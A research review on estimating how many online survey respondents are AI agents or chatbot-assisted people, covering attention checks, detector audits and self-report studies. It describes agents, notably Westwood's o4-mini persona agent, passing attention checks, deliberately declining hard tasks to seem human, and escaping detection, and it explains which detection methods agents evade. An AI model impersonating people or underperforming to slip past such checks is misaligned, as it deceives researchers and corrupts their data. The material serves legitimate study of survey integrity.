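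Prescreening removed nearly three times as many people as the trap questions for a similar improvement, so many of the additional people it removed were probably answering properly. The fall in yes-saying is a generous test of the trap questions, because they flag people for saying yes. The order effect is a fairer test, and it fell by more than half. Some of the remaining order effect may be ordinary human behaviour, since respondents aged 65 and over showed an average effect of 3 points before any screening.

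Voter file matching made the data worse, because the respondents it flagged were, if anything, better than the rest. Only 3 percent of people who declined to give their details said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents evidently supplied details that matched a voter record, perhaps someone else's.

Judging a screen by whether it brings the survey closer to a known result can also mislead. Before screening, the sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent each in the 2024 election, close to the true result. Harris led by 3 points after the trap questions, 6 after prescreening and 7 after voter file matching. According to Mercer, Harris voters were overrepresented among valid respondents, while bogus respondents tended to claim a vote for the winner, so the two errors had nearly cancelled out before screening. In an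 earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to nearly everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points.

None of the three flagged shares is an estimate of AI agents. The closest figure in the study is the 1 percent of written answers that Pew classed as probably AI, some of which began with phrases such as "As an AI". Pew had a language model sort the answers and checked the results against 1,200 answers that people had sorted by hand. But Pew added the AI category only after the hand sorting, so it never measured how accurately the model recognised AI text. Mercer notes that the answers classed as AI had a distinct style and that the model may have missed subtler ones. A person could also have pasted any of the classed answers from a chatbot. The survey took place almost four months before Martherus and colleagues began testing Operator, so even a perfect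 count would be weak evidence about 2026.

### Reading failed checks as bots

Webb and Tangney blamed bots for the bad data they collected on Mechanical Turk. They started with 529 respondents and ended with 14. They removed 193 for being the wrong age or not having English as their main language, 136 for twice failing a quiz on the consent form, and 60 for not finishing. They removed another 16 for failing an attention check, 47 for finishing in under 20 minutes, and 63 for giving strange written answers.

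Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, object that people who were ineligible or failed the consent quiz never took part in the study, so they can't count as bad data. They put the failure rate on the attention checks at about 10 percent. In laboratory studies, where every participant is visibly human, 14 to 18 percent of motivated people fail such checks, and up to 28 percent of unmotivated ones. The 40 percent failure rate on the consent quiz is also within the range for in-person studies. These comparisons show that humans could have produced the same failures, but they can't show that the Mechanical Turk respondents were human, because failure rates depend on how hard the check is.

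Pay and length could explain much of the rest. Cuskley and Sulik estimate that the survey paid about $6 for up to 50 minutes of work. They recommend that online surveys take 5 to 15 minutes. Many people would rush or give up under those conditions.

The attention check results are evidence against crude bots. Of the 140 respondents who completed the survey, 124 gave all three instructed answers. If the three questions had five, four and two options, a script answering at random would pass them all about once in 40 attempts, so random scripts can't have made up most of that group.

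Webb and Tangney's written answers are harder to dismiss because several respondents listed the same phrases in the same order, including "get married" and "buy a car". Cuskley and Sulik reply that people in their early twenties may well expect to do these things. That expectation explains the shared topics but not the shared order. One person answering from several accounts would explain both, and *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All* found such accounts for sale.

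Estimates of bad data on Mechanical Turk vary widely, even when nobody attributes it to bots. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran three surveys between 2018 and 2020 and found no "bot epidemic", but considered 25 to 35 percent of the data dubious. Cuskley and Sulik cite about 40 percent for unfiltered workers. Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science to expect 5 to 10 percent junk, depending on the platform. It is probably too late to settle the matter with new data, because Mechanical Turk was due to close on 30 September 2026, according to an Amazon notice quoted in *Connect*, a sales page from its competitor CloudResearch.

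### An agent that passes

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether attention checks and trap questions would catch a capable autonomous agent. The agent, called a "synthetic respondent", used OpenAI's o4-mini model. Westwood ran it 300 times, each time with a new persona whose age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state came from a weighted random draw.

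Each persona answered 20 attention checks taken from four academic papers, one of which aimed to detect AI. Eight checks specified which answer to give, nine tested reading comprehension, two asked for a promise to pay attention, and one was a reasoning problem. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 answers, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. In every run, it also rejected all six impossible or wildly unlikely claims, including having visited the moon and having been elected president.

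The 99.8 percent is the pass rate for individual questions. The 10 errors came from at most 10 personas, so at least 290 of the 300, or 97 percent, passed all 20 checks. A researcher who excluded anyone with a single failure would have kept nearly all of the personas.

404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time", which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without running the part of the software that operates a web page, so the figure doesn't cover detection by mouse movements, typing or network address. He demonstrated the complete process separately.

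Westwood published the code that generates his agent's answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey. Others can therefore check the 99.8 percent figure, but they can't as easily check how the agent would fare in a live survey. Rothschild and colleagues are thus only partly right to complain that he withheld his code and that nobody can validate his central claims. Westwood doesn't claim to know how many such agents are at work.

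All 300 personas also used the same model and instructions, so the result is weak evidence about other agents. In Gordon's trial, for example, the attention checks caught about a third of agent runs.

Attention checks and questions about impossible claims also did poorly in a comparison of AI agents with people known to be human. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests separated the two groups. The other seven, including the attention check and the impossible claims, either caught fewer than 5 percent of the agents or wrongly flagged more than 16 percent of the humans. The researchers had told their commercial agents not to report impossible events, so those questions might catch more agents that haven't been given this instruction.

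Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, so that is between 0.6 and 3.3 percent of an average sample. Attention checks can't measure a share of agents that small when a larger share of honest people fail them.

### When the failure rate falls

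As agents improve, most participants who still fail attention checks are careless humans or scripted bots. Suppose a check flags 2 percent of attentive people, 50 percent of careless people, 80 percent of scripted bots and 0.2 percent of autonomous agents. The table shows three samples of 1,000 participants.

| Attentive people | Careless people | Scripted bots | Autonomous agents | Flagged share |
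|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 10.7% |
| 850 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 6.7% |
| 850 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 4.2% |

In the second sample, agents replace the scripted bots. In the third, half of the careless people also have an agent take the survey for them. The third sample has twice as many machines as the first, but the share of participants flagged by the checks is less than half as large. A researcher who used failed checks to track bots over time would wrongly conclude that their number was falling.

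Pew's measures of data quality have the same weakness. An agent that answers sensibly doesn't claim to have been to space, says yes only where its persona would, and writes relevant text. Adding such agents to a survey would therefore lower the rates of yes-saying and problematic written answers. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, the rule of thumb that careful and coherent responses are good data is no longer reliable.

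### Is a perfect record suspicious?

If agents pass more often than people, a perfect record could be a warning sign. Westwood suggests looking for unnaturally consistent answers and for knowledge that few people have. His agent named 74.8 percent of American state capitals, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person. Its answers to a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. This statistic measures how closely the answers to related questions agree.

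But Westwood had no human sample to compare these results with. The agent was also less consistent on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, where its alpha was only 0.49 because it refused to endorse some of the statements. And it named only 30 percent of the capitals when its persona hadn't finished high school.

Ordinary survey participants also often have perfect records. In *A mental model of obesity*, a study of public beliefs in Ireland, Britain and the United States, 98 percent of participants passed an attention check that required them to remember an earlier task, and over 99 percent gave consistent ages. In *Judging the unseen*, participants read about an assault and answered three questions about it. Of the 174 the researchers kept, 72 percent got all three right. Most errors were on the question about where the assault took place, so the share of perfect records depended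 largely on how hard that question was.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 participants are agents that never make a mistake. If the 990 humans did as well as those in the obesity study, 980 participants would pass the attention check, and 1.0 percent of them would be agents. If the humans did as well as those in the assault study, 727 participants would have a perfect record, and 1.4 percent of them would be agents. Since agents make up 1 percent of the whole sample, knowing that a participant has a perfect record barely helps a researcher judge whether that participant is an agent.

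Adding more checks helps only to a limited extent. If people passed each of 20 checks 98 percent of the time and their errors were independent, 67 percent would still pass all 20. The real figure would probably be higher because failures cluster in the same people, as they did in Pew's survey.

Using the share of participants with perfect records to estimate prevalence, without identifying individual agents, works no better. With the assault questions, replacing 1 percent of the humans with faultless agents would raise that share by less than 0.3 percentage points, while its standard error in a sample of 1,000 is 1.4 points. The researcher would also need to know how often humans get those exact questions right, and can't measure this in an online sample that may already contain agents. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people in person, and fewer than 2 percent failed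 the easier tests.

Harder questions separate people from agents less well when the agents answer below their ability, as Westwood's did. He asked it to do things that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly or writing a Fortran program. It declined 97.7 percent of the time, and most of its attempts came when it was playing a persona with a postgraduate degree, for whom success would be least surprising to a researcher.

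## How many survey-takers were AI agents when researchers looked for them?

An agent that answers every question well may still leave traces in the browser it uses. In early 2026, a team led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, looked for these traces in 5,200 survey responses. The team registered its plan before collecting the data and published the results in April as *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*.

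The responses came in 13 batches of about 400 from 10 platforms. Some platforms were direct panels, which recruit and manage their own participants. Others were marketplaces, which pass on participants from many suppliers, or hybrids of the two. The main detector was an automated check of the browser environment. Verasight (2026), a company whose panel was in the study, says the check monitors automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools, navigation patterns and session data. The team also used six behavioural indicators, including mouse movement and a commercial risk score.

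Researchers flagged 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk as AI agents, and at most 1 percent on every other platform. According to Retraction Watch, the flagged share across the other 12 batches, about 4,800 responses, was under 1 percent. Those batches together therefore had fewer than 48 flagged responses, compared with 64 in a single Mechanical Turk batch of 400 at the 16 percent rate. The batches were too small to rank the other platforms. For example, four flags in 400 responses would have a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.5 percent.

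### Scripted bots or language models

Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses showed "low consistency, low comprehension, low honesty". His team also ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, and the chatbots did better than the humans on nearly every measure of quality, and far better than the flagged responses. The team concluded that it had mostly caught older, scripted bots.

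This is a reasonable guess about the flagged responses, but three well-known products are a narrow basis for judging what an AI agent's answers look like. A cheaper model or a clumsily written program could do much worse. Gordon reported that when Prolific tested its detector, only the agent that Prolific's engineers had built to avoid detection, one of five tested, failed the attention checks at a significant rate.

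If the detector catches crude programs and misses good ones, all the responses it flags will look crude, however many good agents are in the sample.

Some of the flagged respondents may have been people. Suspected bots on Mechanical Turk had earlier turned out to be largely humans using bought accounts, and a person who fills in forms with a script might well trigger a check for automation. Careless answers alone evidently don't trigger it, since the check flagged at most 1 percent of respondents on the marketplaces, where the human data was worse than on the direct panels.

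### What the pilot test supports

The detector flagged none of the humans in its pilot (124, by Retraction Watch's count), but its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent, so every flag outside Mechanical Turk could be a mistake. Even at that rate, the corrected prevalence on Mechanical Turk is 9 to 14 percent, before allowing for sampling error. This assumes that human workers on Mechanical Turk set off the check no more often than the highly rated Prolific members in the pilot. The estimate also covers automation in general, since the check doesn't distinguish scripts from language models.

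Agents that the detector missed are a harder problem. Even if the pilot's five agents were a random sample of those in use, the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 55 percent, and a flagged share of 1 percent could mean a prevalence of 1.8 percent. The five may not be representative, since four of them were the familiar ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, so sensitivity could be even lower.

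Someone who wanted to earn money from surveys would have reason to choose an agent that is harder to detect. Gasior (2026), in *We went looking for survey bots. Here's what we found*, describes tests by the survey company Conjointly of several agents that anyone can buy. Most run on a remote machine, sometimes in another country, which makes them easier to detect. Agents that run on the user's own computer are harder to detect because they use that person's real network address and cookies. Conjointly still caught the ones it tried, mainly by their typing and mouse movements, but Gasior considers custom-built agents a more serious threat. A pilot with one custom agent can't establish a check's sensitivity to all the others that people might build.

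### Who can check the detector?

Prolific paid for the audit, owns the detector and runs the type of panel that performed best. Two of the seven authors, including Gordon, work for the company, and a third used to advise it. Westwood, whose agent had prompted much of the alarm, told Retraction Watch that he had declined the team's invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that nobody could verify the study's claims because the company had not made its detector available to outside researchers.

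Gordon's main answer is the pilot, which he said "gives us a lot of confidence" in the detector. The academics on the team who have no ties to Prolific told Retraction Watch that the company didn't pay them for their work. Natalia Pinzón, a University of California geographer who has researched the reliability of online surveys and took no part in the audit, called it "rigorous" and "well done". Her research suggests that dishonest humans are a bigger problem than chatbots.

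Westwood is right on the central point. Pre-registration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data, and independent co-authors can check the calculations, but neither reveals how many agents the detector misses. Prolific's customers can turn on the check in their own studies and see which participants it flags, but they don't learn which agents it misses.

Prolific has offered a limited test of its checks. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run his agent against them. That would be worth doing, but it would measure only the checks' sensitivity to one agent. A better test would let outsiders put many agents and many ordinary people through the checks and publish every result. Prolific could allow this without revealing how its detector works.

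The complaint about secrecy applies to both sides. Gordon and Rothschild, who both worked on the audit, had already joined others in criticising Westwood for withholding code. They also criticised a separate audit of one platform, by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, for omitting the questionnaire, sampling protocol and analysis method. Without these, Rothschild and colleagues argued, readers can't tell whether a reported contamination rate is real or a product of the method. The same argument applies to a rate from a closed detector.

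Prolific had conflicting commercial interests in the study's results. Finding agents on competitors' platforms would have helped its business, so the study is more credible for having found almost none outside Mechanical Turk. But Prolific also benefits if researchers keep trusting online surveys, and the study's other main finding, that direct panels supply much better human data than marketplaces, favours Prolific's own business model.

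In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive cites the study's estimate that a good-quality respondent costs $8.26 on a direct panel and $74.43 on a marketplace (Bradley, 2026). A Prolific marketing page claims that the study "proves" that fears about AI agents polluting research are overblown, but the study can't prove this because its detector's sensitivity is unknown.

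Prolific promises customers twice their money back for any participant its detector flags, so the company pays for an agent on its own panel only when the detector catches it. The sums are probably too small to have influenced the detector's design, but this incentive is another reason to want an outside test.

### What other companies counted

CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research*, posted a week after Westwood's paper came out in late 2025, reported no confirmed case of an AI agent completing a survey among the 300 million surveys the company had reviewed over the previous year. CloudResearch competes with Prolific and sells access to a panel called Connect, the Sentry screening system that Pew tested, and a survey platform called Engage with built-in bot detection.

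According to Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived*, CloudResearch was confident a few months later that it had detected agents working with no human involved, in less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Most were badly built and easy to catch, but a handful were sophisticated and expensive.

Robinson doesn't give the number of agents or the total from which he calculated their share. He also keeps the detection method secret to avoid helping the people who build the agents. He measures traffic, which may include attempts that didn't end in a completed questionnaire.

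The figure is probably a count of confirmed cases rather than an estimate of prevalence. According to Gordon, CloudResearch has reported that it recognises genuine humans with more than 99 percent accuracy. If the accuracy were 99.5 percent, the detector would wrongly flag 0.5 percent of humans, at least five times the share of agents that Robinson reports. CloudResearch presumably dismissed most of its flags after a closer look or used a much stricter rule. Either way, the total omits agents that it never suspected or couldn't confirm. The change from no agents to a few is also weak evidence of growth, since the company was expanding its detection systems at the same time.

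CloudResearch benefits if people trust its panels and worry about those of other companies. The page where it reported no confirmed agents also has a promotional video for Engage, with a warning that people are using AI tools and agents to flood surveys with bot responses "by the thousands".

The two companies also disagree about whether using AI agents to take surveys would be profitable. Gordon argues that survey rewards are low, that good platforms allow one account per person, and that anyone caught loses their earnings and their access. CloudResearch estimates that an agent costs about 5 cents per survey, compared with a reward of $1.50, and calls the incentive "overwhelming". This estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining accounts that can pass an identity check, which CloudResearch's own article lists as one of the main obstacles.

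Conjointly sells survey software and research, and gets respondents from outside panel suppliers. In March 2026 it decided to look for AI agents among these respondents. Gasior describes a survey of 200 Americans that used visual puzzles from *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research*. Depending on the puzzle, people succeed 78 to 96 percent of the time and bots fail 51 to nearly 100 percent.

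Conjointly then used Bayes' theorem to turn each respondent's results into a probability of being a bot. The calculation needs a starting assumption about the share of bots, so the company tried five, from 5 to 25 percent. The number of people rated more likely than not to be bots ranged from 8 (4 percent) under the lowest assumption to 16 (8 percent) under the highest.

Gasior thinks the true share is near the lower end, and the results support this. When Conjointly assumed that 25 percent of survey-takers were AI agents, it found only 8 percent to be suspect, so that assumption was evidently too high. Assuming 5 percent produced a closer match, with 4 percent suspect. But Conjointly didn't try anything below 5 percent, which might have produced even fewer suspects.

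Many of the suspects had rushed through the survey. Gasior takes this as a sign that they were human, because agents that work from screenshots tend to be slower than people in a hurry. After excluding them, he puts the share of possible bots at no more than 2 to 3 percent. But in his published counts, the remaining suspects range from 4 (2 percent) under the lowest starting assumption to 10 (5 percent) under the highest.

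Gasior thinks even most of these suspects were likely inattentive people, since they used many different devices and a large bot operation would probably use uniform equipment. This explanation fits less well with the fact that all 8 suspects under the lowest assumption were women, compared with half of the other respondents, and he wonders whether someone was trying to fill a quota. However, Conjointly found this pattern by searching for the biggest differences between the two groups, and a striking difference can easily arise by chance among 8 people.

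The count also leaves out any agents among the 109 other respondents whom Conjointly had excluded for inattention, speeding, not finishing and similar reasons. It therefore estimates how many agents get past the company's ordinary checks, which is useful to its customers but can't be compared directly with the share of agents among everyone who entered a survey.

### An audit from outside the industry

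Early in 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific samples, because the response times followed unusual patterns. Chetverikov (2026) objected in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel's team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its markers weren't enough to establish that the sample contained any bots.

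The audit by Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026, is much stronger. All nine authors work at universities, and their data and materials are public. They surveyed 893 people on seven platforms. An earlier version of the paper reported the same range of results, so the data are older than the publication date suggests.

The researchers counted a participant as an AI agent if they failed at least one of the five tests that had best separated known agents from known humans. The most effective test checked for typing that was too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, and pasting patterns that people don't normally produce. Another used questions that AI models can answer but most people can't. Two used hidden instructions, and the fifth was reCAPTCHA, a commercial risk score.

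Together the tests flagged 5 of the 211 people who took the survey in person, or 2.4 percent. They flagged every completed run by an agent working alone, except for one agent whose designer knew the tests in advance. They were less reliable when a person helped the agent and caught only 67 percent of such runs by ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser.

| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | Corrected estimate |
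|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% | none |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

The estimates in the last column use the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a false positive rate of 2.4 percent. They are probably too high, because the false positive rate comes from people who answered in front of a research assistant and had little opportunity to look things up or paste text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that online participants may do both and fail the tests as a result.

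The estimates are sensitive to this assumption. If 6 percent of ordinary people fail when they take the survey alone at home, the estimate falls to zero for Prolific and 3 percent for Verasight. It would still be 14 percent for the Qualtrics panel and 37 percent for Mechanical Turk, so modest human cheating can't explain all the failures on those two.

The flagged respondents changed the results, whether or not they were AI agents. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, and those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average was small enough to be due to chance.

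### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date | Population | Detector | Validation | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudResearch | Late 2025 | 300 million surveys reviewed in a year | Sentry and other checks, details secret | No error rates given with the count | No confirmed agents |
| Robinson | A few months later | Traffic on CloudResearch's platforms | Secret | No error rates given with the count | Under 0.1% |
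| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | April 2026 | 5,200 respondents, 10 platforms | Prolific's browser check, plus six behavioural indicators | No errors on 125 agent runs and 124 humans | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| Gasior | May 2026 | 200 Americans who had passed other checks | Visual puzzles | Error rates from another study | 4–8% |
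| Zhang and colleagues | October 2026 | 893 respondents, seven platforms | Failing any of five tests | 2.4% of 211 humans failed, as did all agents working alone without knowledge of the tests | 41% on Mechanical Turk, 6–20% elsewhere |

The two large audits both covered Verasight and Mechanical Turk. On Verasight, Prolific's detector flagged at most 1 percent of respondents, while 8.6 percent failed one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. On Mechanical Turk, the detector flagged 11 to 16 percent, while 41 percent failed the test. CloudResearch supplied Zhang and colleagues' Mechanical Turk sample, so the two groups of workers may have differed.

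The gap exists partly because the detectors respond to different things. Someone who pastes an answer from a chatbot is using an ordinary browser, so a check for automated environments should not flag them, but the typing test may. AI-assisted people and false positives could therefore account for most of the gap. However, Sehgal and colleagues found chatbot use in only 1 percent of the submissions they observed, though a survey with questions that most people can't answer would tempt more of them than usual to get help.

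Prolific's check may also be missing agents that the typing test catches. To find out, someone would have to run both detectors on the same respondents, with Prolific's permission.

CloudResearch's figure is even further from the academic one. Robinson reports agents in less than 0.1 percent of traffic, but Zhang and colleagues found that 10.8 percent of respondents on the company's Connect panel failed a test, a rate over a hundred times as high. Robinson counted confirmed agents, while Zhang and colleagues counted everyone who did something that people tested in person rarely do. The share of agents on Connect could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

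Verasight tells its customers that two independent studies found "near zero evidence" of AI agents among its respondents. One is the audit that Prolific funded, and the other, judging by the platforms it covered, is the one by Zhang and colleagues. In that study, Verasight's failure rate was more than three times that of people whom the researchers watched take the survey in person, a statistically significant difference. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) err in the other direction in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal. They treat every failed test as an agent and conclude that bots have significantly penetrated all the major platforms, even though Prolific's failure rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people tested in person.

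## How often do human participants hand their answers to a chatbot?

A person who pastes an answer from ChatGPT and an agent that writes its own leave much the same text behind, so a detector that looks only at text counts both. Let A be the share of participants who are agents and H the share who are AI-assisted people, and let Seₐ and Seₕ be the detector's sensitivity to each group. The flagged share is then

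p = Seₐ × A + Seₕ × H + (1 − Sp) × (1 − A − H)

Even when all the error rates are known, this is one equation with two unknowns, the share of agents (A) and the share of AI-assisted people (H). Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of each group and no one else. It would flag 9 percent of a sample with 1 percent agents and 9 percent AI-assisted people, and the same percentage of a sample with 10 percent agents and no AI-assisted people. To find A, a researcher needs a separate estimate of H, which is probably larger than A.

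The rate is hard to measure. Westwood and Frederick audited one platform, looking for AI use through typing speed and pasting, according to Zhang and colleagues. Rothschild and colleagues describe what the audit found as presumed assistance, and argue that the rate would have been lower if the auditors had first taken the usual steps to discourage AI use. Zhang and colleagues' own tests may undercount, since they may miss people who use a chatbot only to improve their answers.

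### What people admit

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34 percent said yes. About a quarter used them sometimes and fewer than 10 percent very often, according to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*. The most common reason they gave was that they had trouble expressing their thoughts.

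The researchers promised that admitting to AI use would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies, but people have other reasons to hide it. Non-users often described AI use as cheating, and users presumably know that others see it that way. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 language-model users said they had hidden their use at some point.

Some participants deny using a chatbot despite strong evidence that they did. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts. They identified 31 as ChatGPT users from evidence such as implausibly fast work or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of the 31 admitted it.

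Dividing the share who confess by this admission rate may not give a reliable estimate of chatbot use. The rate is based on only 31 people, and people who leave such obvious traces may not be typical of users. Among workers who faced no restrictions, 15.8 percent confessed, which would imply that 45 percent had used a chatbot. A text classifier gave an estimate of 27.6 percent for the same group.

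Asking people not to use AI may also make them less honest about it. When the instructions included this request, the share of workers who admitted using AI fell from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. This looks like concealment, but each group had only about 80 workers, and the request was followed by more admissions when the researchers also blocked pasting.

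A list experiment gives people more privacy. One randomly chosen group reads a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true. Another group reads the same statements plus a sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements apply to them, and

prevalence = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. Students who saw four harmless statements agreed with 1.821 on average, while those who also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT agreed with 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7 percent had cheated, but only 9.6 percent admitted it when asked directly.

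This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, so its 95 percent interval runs from 10 to 37 percent. The direct question had a standard error of 1.4 points with half as many students. A list experiment also fails if people lie about their count, or if the sensitive statement changes how they respond to the harmless ones.

Sehgal and colleagues made the same comparison on Prolific in July 2026. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. A list experiment with 1,996 other workers gave an estimate of 14.2 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a gap of about 8 points. Workers may have less reason to hide AI use than the Vietnamese students, whose university can expel repeat offenders.

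Another indirect method is to ask people about their peers. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 university students. According to the University of Chicago, about 60 percent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. The students may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both, as KQED notes, so the 90 percent figure is not a corrected estimate of AI use.

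### Text classifiers and pasting

Some of the highest estimates come from 2023, when researchers began testing workers' writing for signs of ChatGPT. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to shorten medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. They used it to estimate that the workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 percent of their summaries.

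That range comes from two settings of the classifier and doesn't include sampling error. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries a probability above 50 percent of being AI-generated, and it gave 15 of them a probability of at least 98 percent. The confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20 to 61 percent.

Pasting is a much weaker sign of AI use. Workers pasted text in 89 percent of the summaries, but many had copied phrases or whole passages from the abstract itself. Comparing each pasted summary with the abstract gave better evidence. Of the 13 that shared less than a tenth of their text with it, the classifier marked 10 as AI.

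In July 2023 a larger team, Veselovsky and colleagues, gave the same task to 168 Prolific workers and estimated AI use at 33 to 35 percent, depending on how they converted the classifier's scores into a share. Both teams chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so neither result is a good guide to AI use on a typical questionnaire.

Rilla and colleagues reported an even higher figure from a Prolific pilot study, in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They first present what appears to be the same figure as the share of submissions that clearly involved AI, but their detailed account supports only the claim about copying and pasting. Some answers plainly came from a chatbot, including one that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but other participants may have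 copied a question to look something up. The 45 percent is therefore best read as an upper bound on AI use through the clipboard, and it doesn't cover people who photographed the page or retyped an answer.

In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and recorded that 4.7 percent of participants tried to copy or paste. The drop from 45 percent doesn't show how much AI use the block prevented, because the researchers also added other checks and blocking removes part of the evidence. Several participants who had passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

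Many researchers instead rely on their own impressions to judge whether participants used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed AI use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. These figures count researchers who suspected AI use, so they don't show what share of workers used it. Of the survey's own 155 respondents, 9 admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

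### A record of every keystroke

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, combined pasting with other evidence in a more ordinary survey. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 Americans on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about privacy and drones, and recorded keystrokes, tab changes and the text that participants copied or pasted. They suspected AI use if a participant did any of the following:

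- copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere
- pasted text at least once for every open-ended question
- pasted something that named a chatbot, such as the "Ask ChatGPT" label from its website
- admitted using AI

In the basic five-minute survey, these rules flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is 4 people out of 50, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 19 percent. Also on Prolific, the rules flagged 1 of 50 people in a longer version and nobody in a version that asked people not to use AI. None of the differences between the Prolific versions was statistically significant. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI.

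The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but chatbot use may not explain all of it. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related network addresses, which suggests that some were working together or that one person had several accounts. Of the suspected AI users, most of whom were on Mechanical Turk, 67 percent answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others. Current chatbots answered it easily, and Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random.

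The study had no independent record of who used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin developed the rules by inspecting the responses, then noted that the rules flagged every response they had found suspicious. Some of this agreement is expected, since they developed and checked the rules on the same data. Two raters who judged only the written answers disagreed with the rules about 17 participants. The second rule would also flag a person who wrote an answer in a separate document without AI and pasted it in.

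People who retype a chatbot's answer would escape detection. Xu and Malkin doubt that many would bother, because retyping saves no time. It does save thought, however. Speed was also a poor guide to who had used a chatbot. The suspected users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers who look for unusually fast answers may be catching careless people rather than chatbot users.

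Xu and Malkin believe that no agents took part, because agents that operate a browser were not yet widely available. They tested three such agents in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so a researcher using the same rules today could mistake it for a person using a chatbot. Anthropic's agent filled in the form without producing any keyboard events, and Google's refused every survey. The Perplexity and Anthropic agents disclosed their use of AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, far more often than the people on Prolific did, but nobody had instructed the agents to lie when asked.

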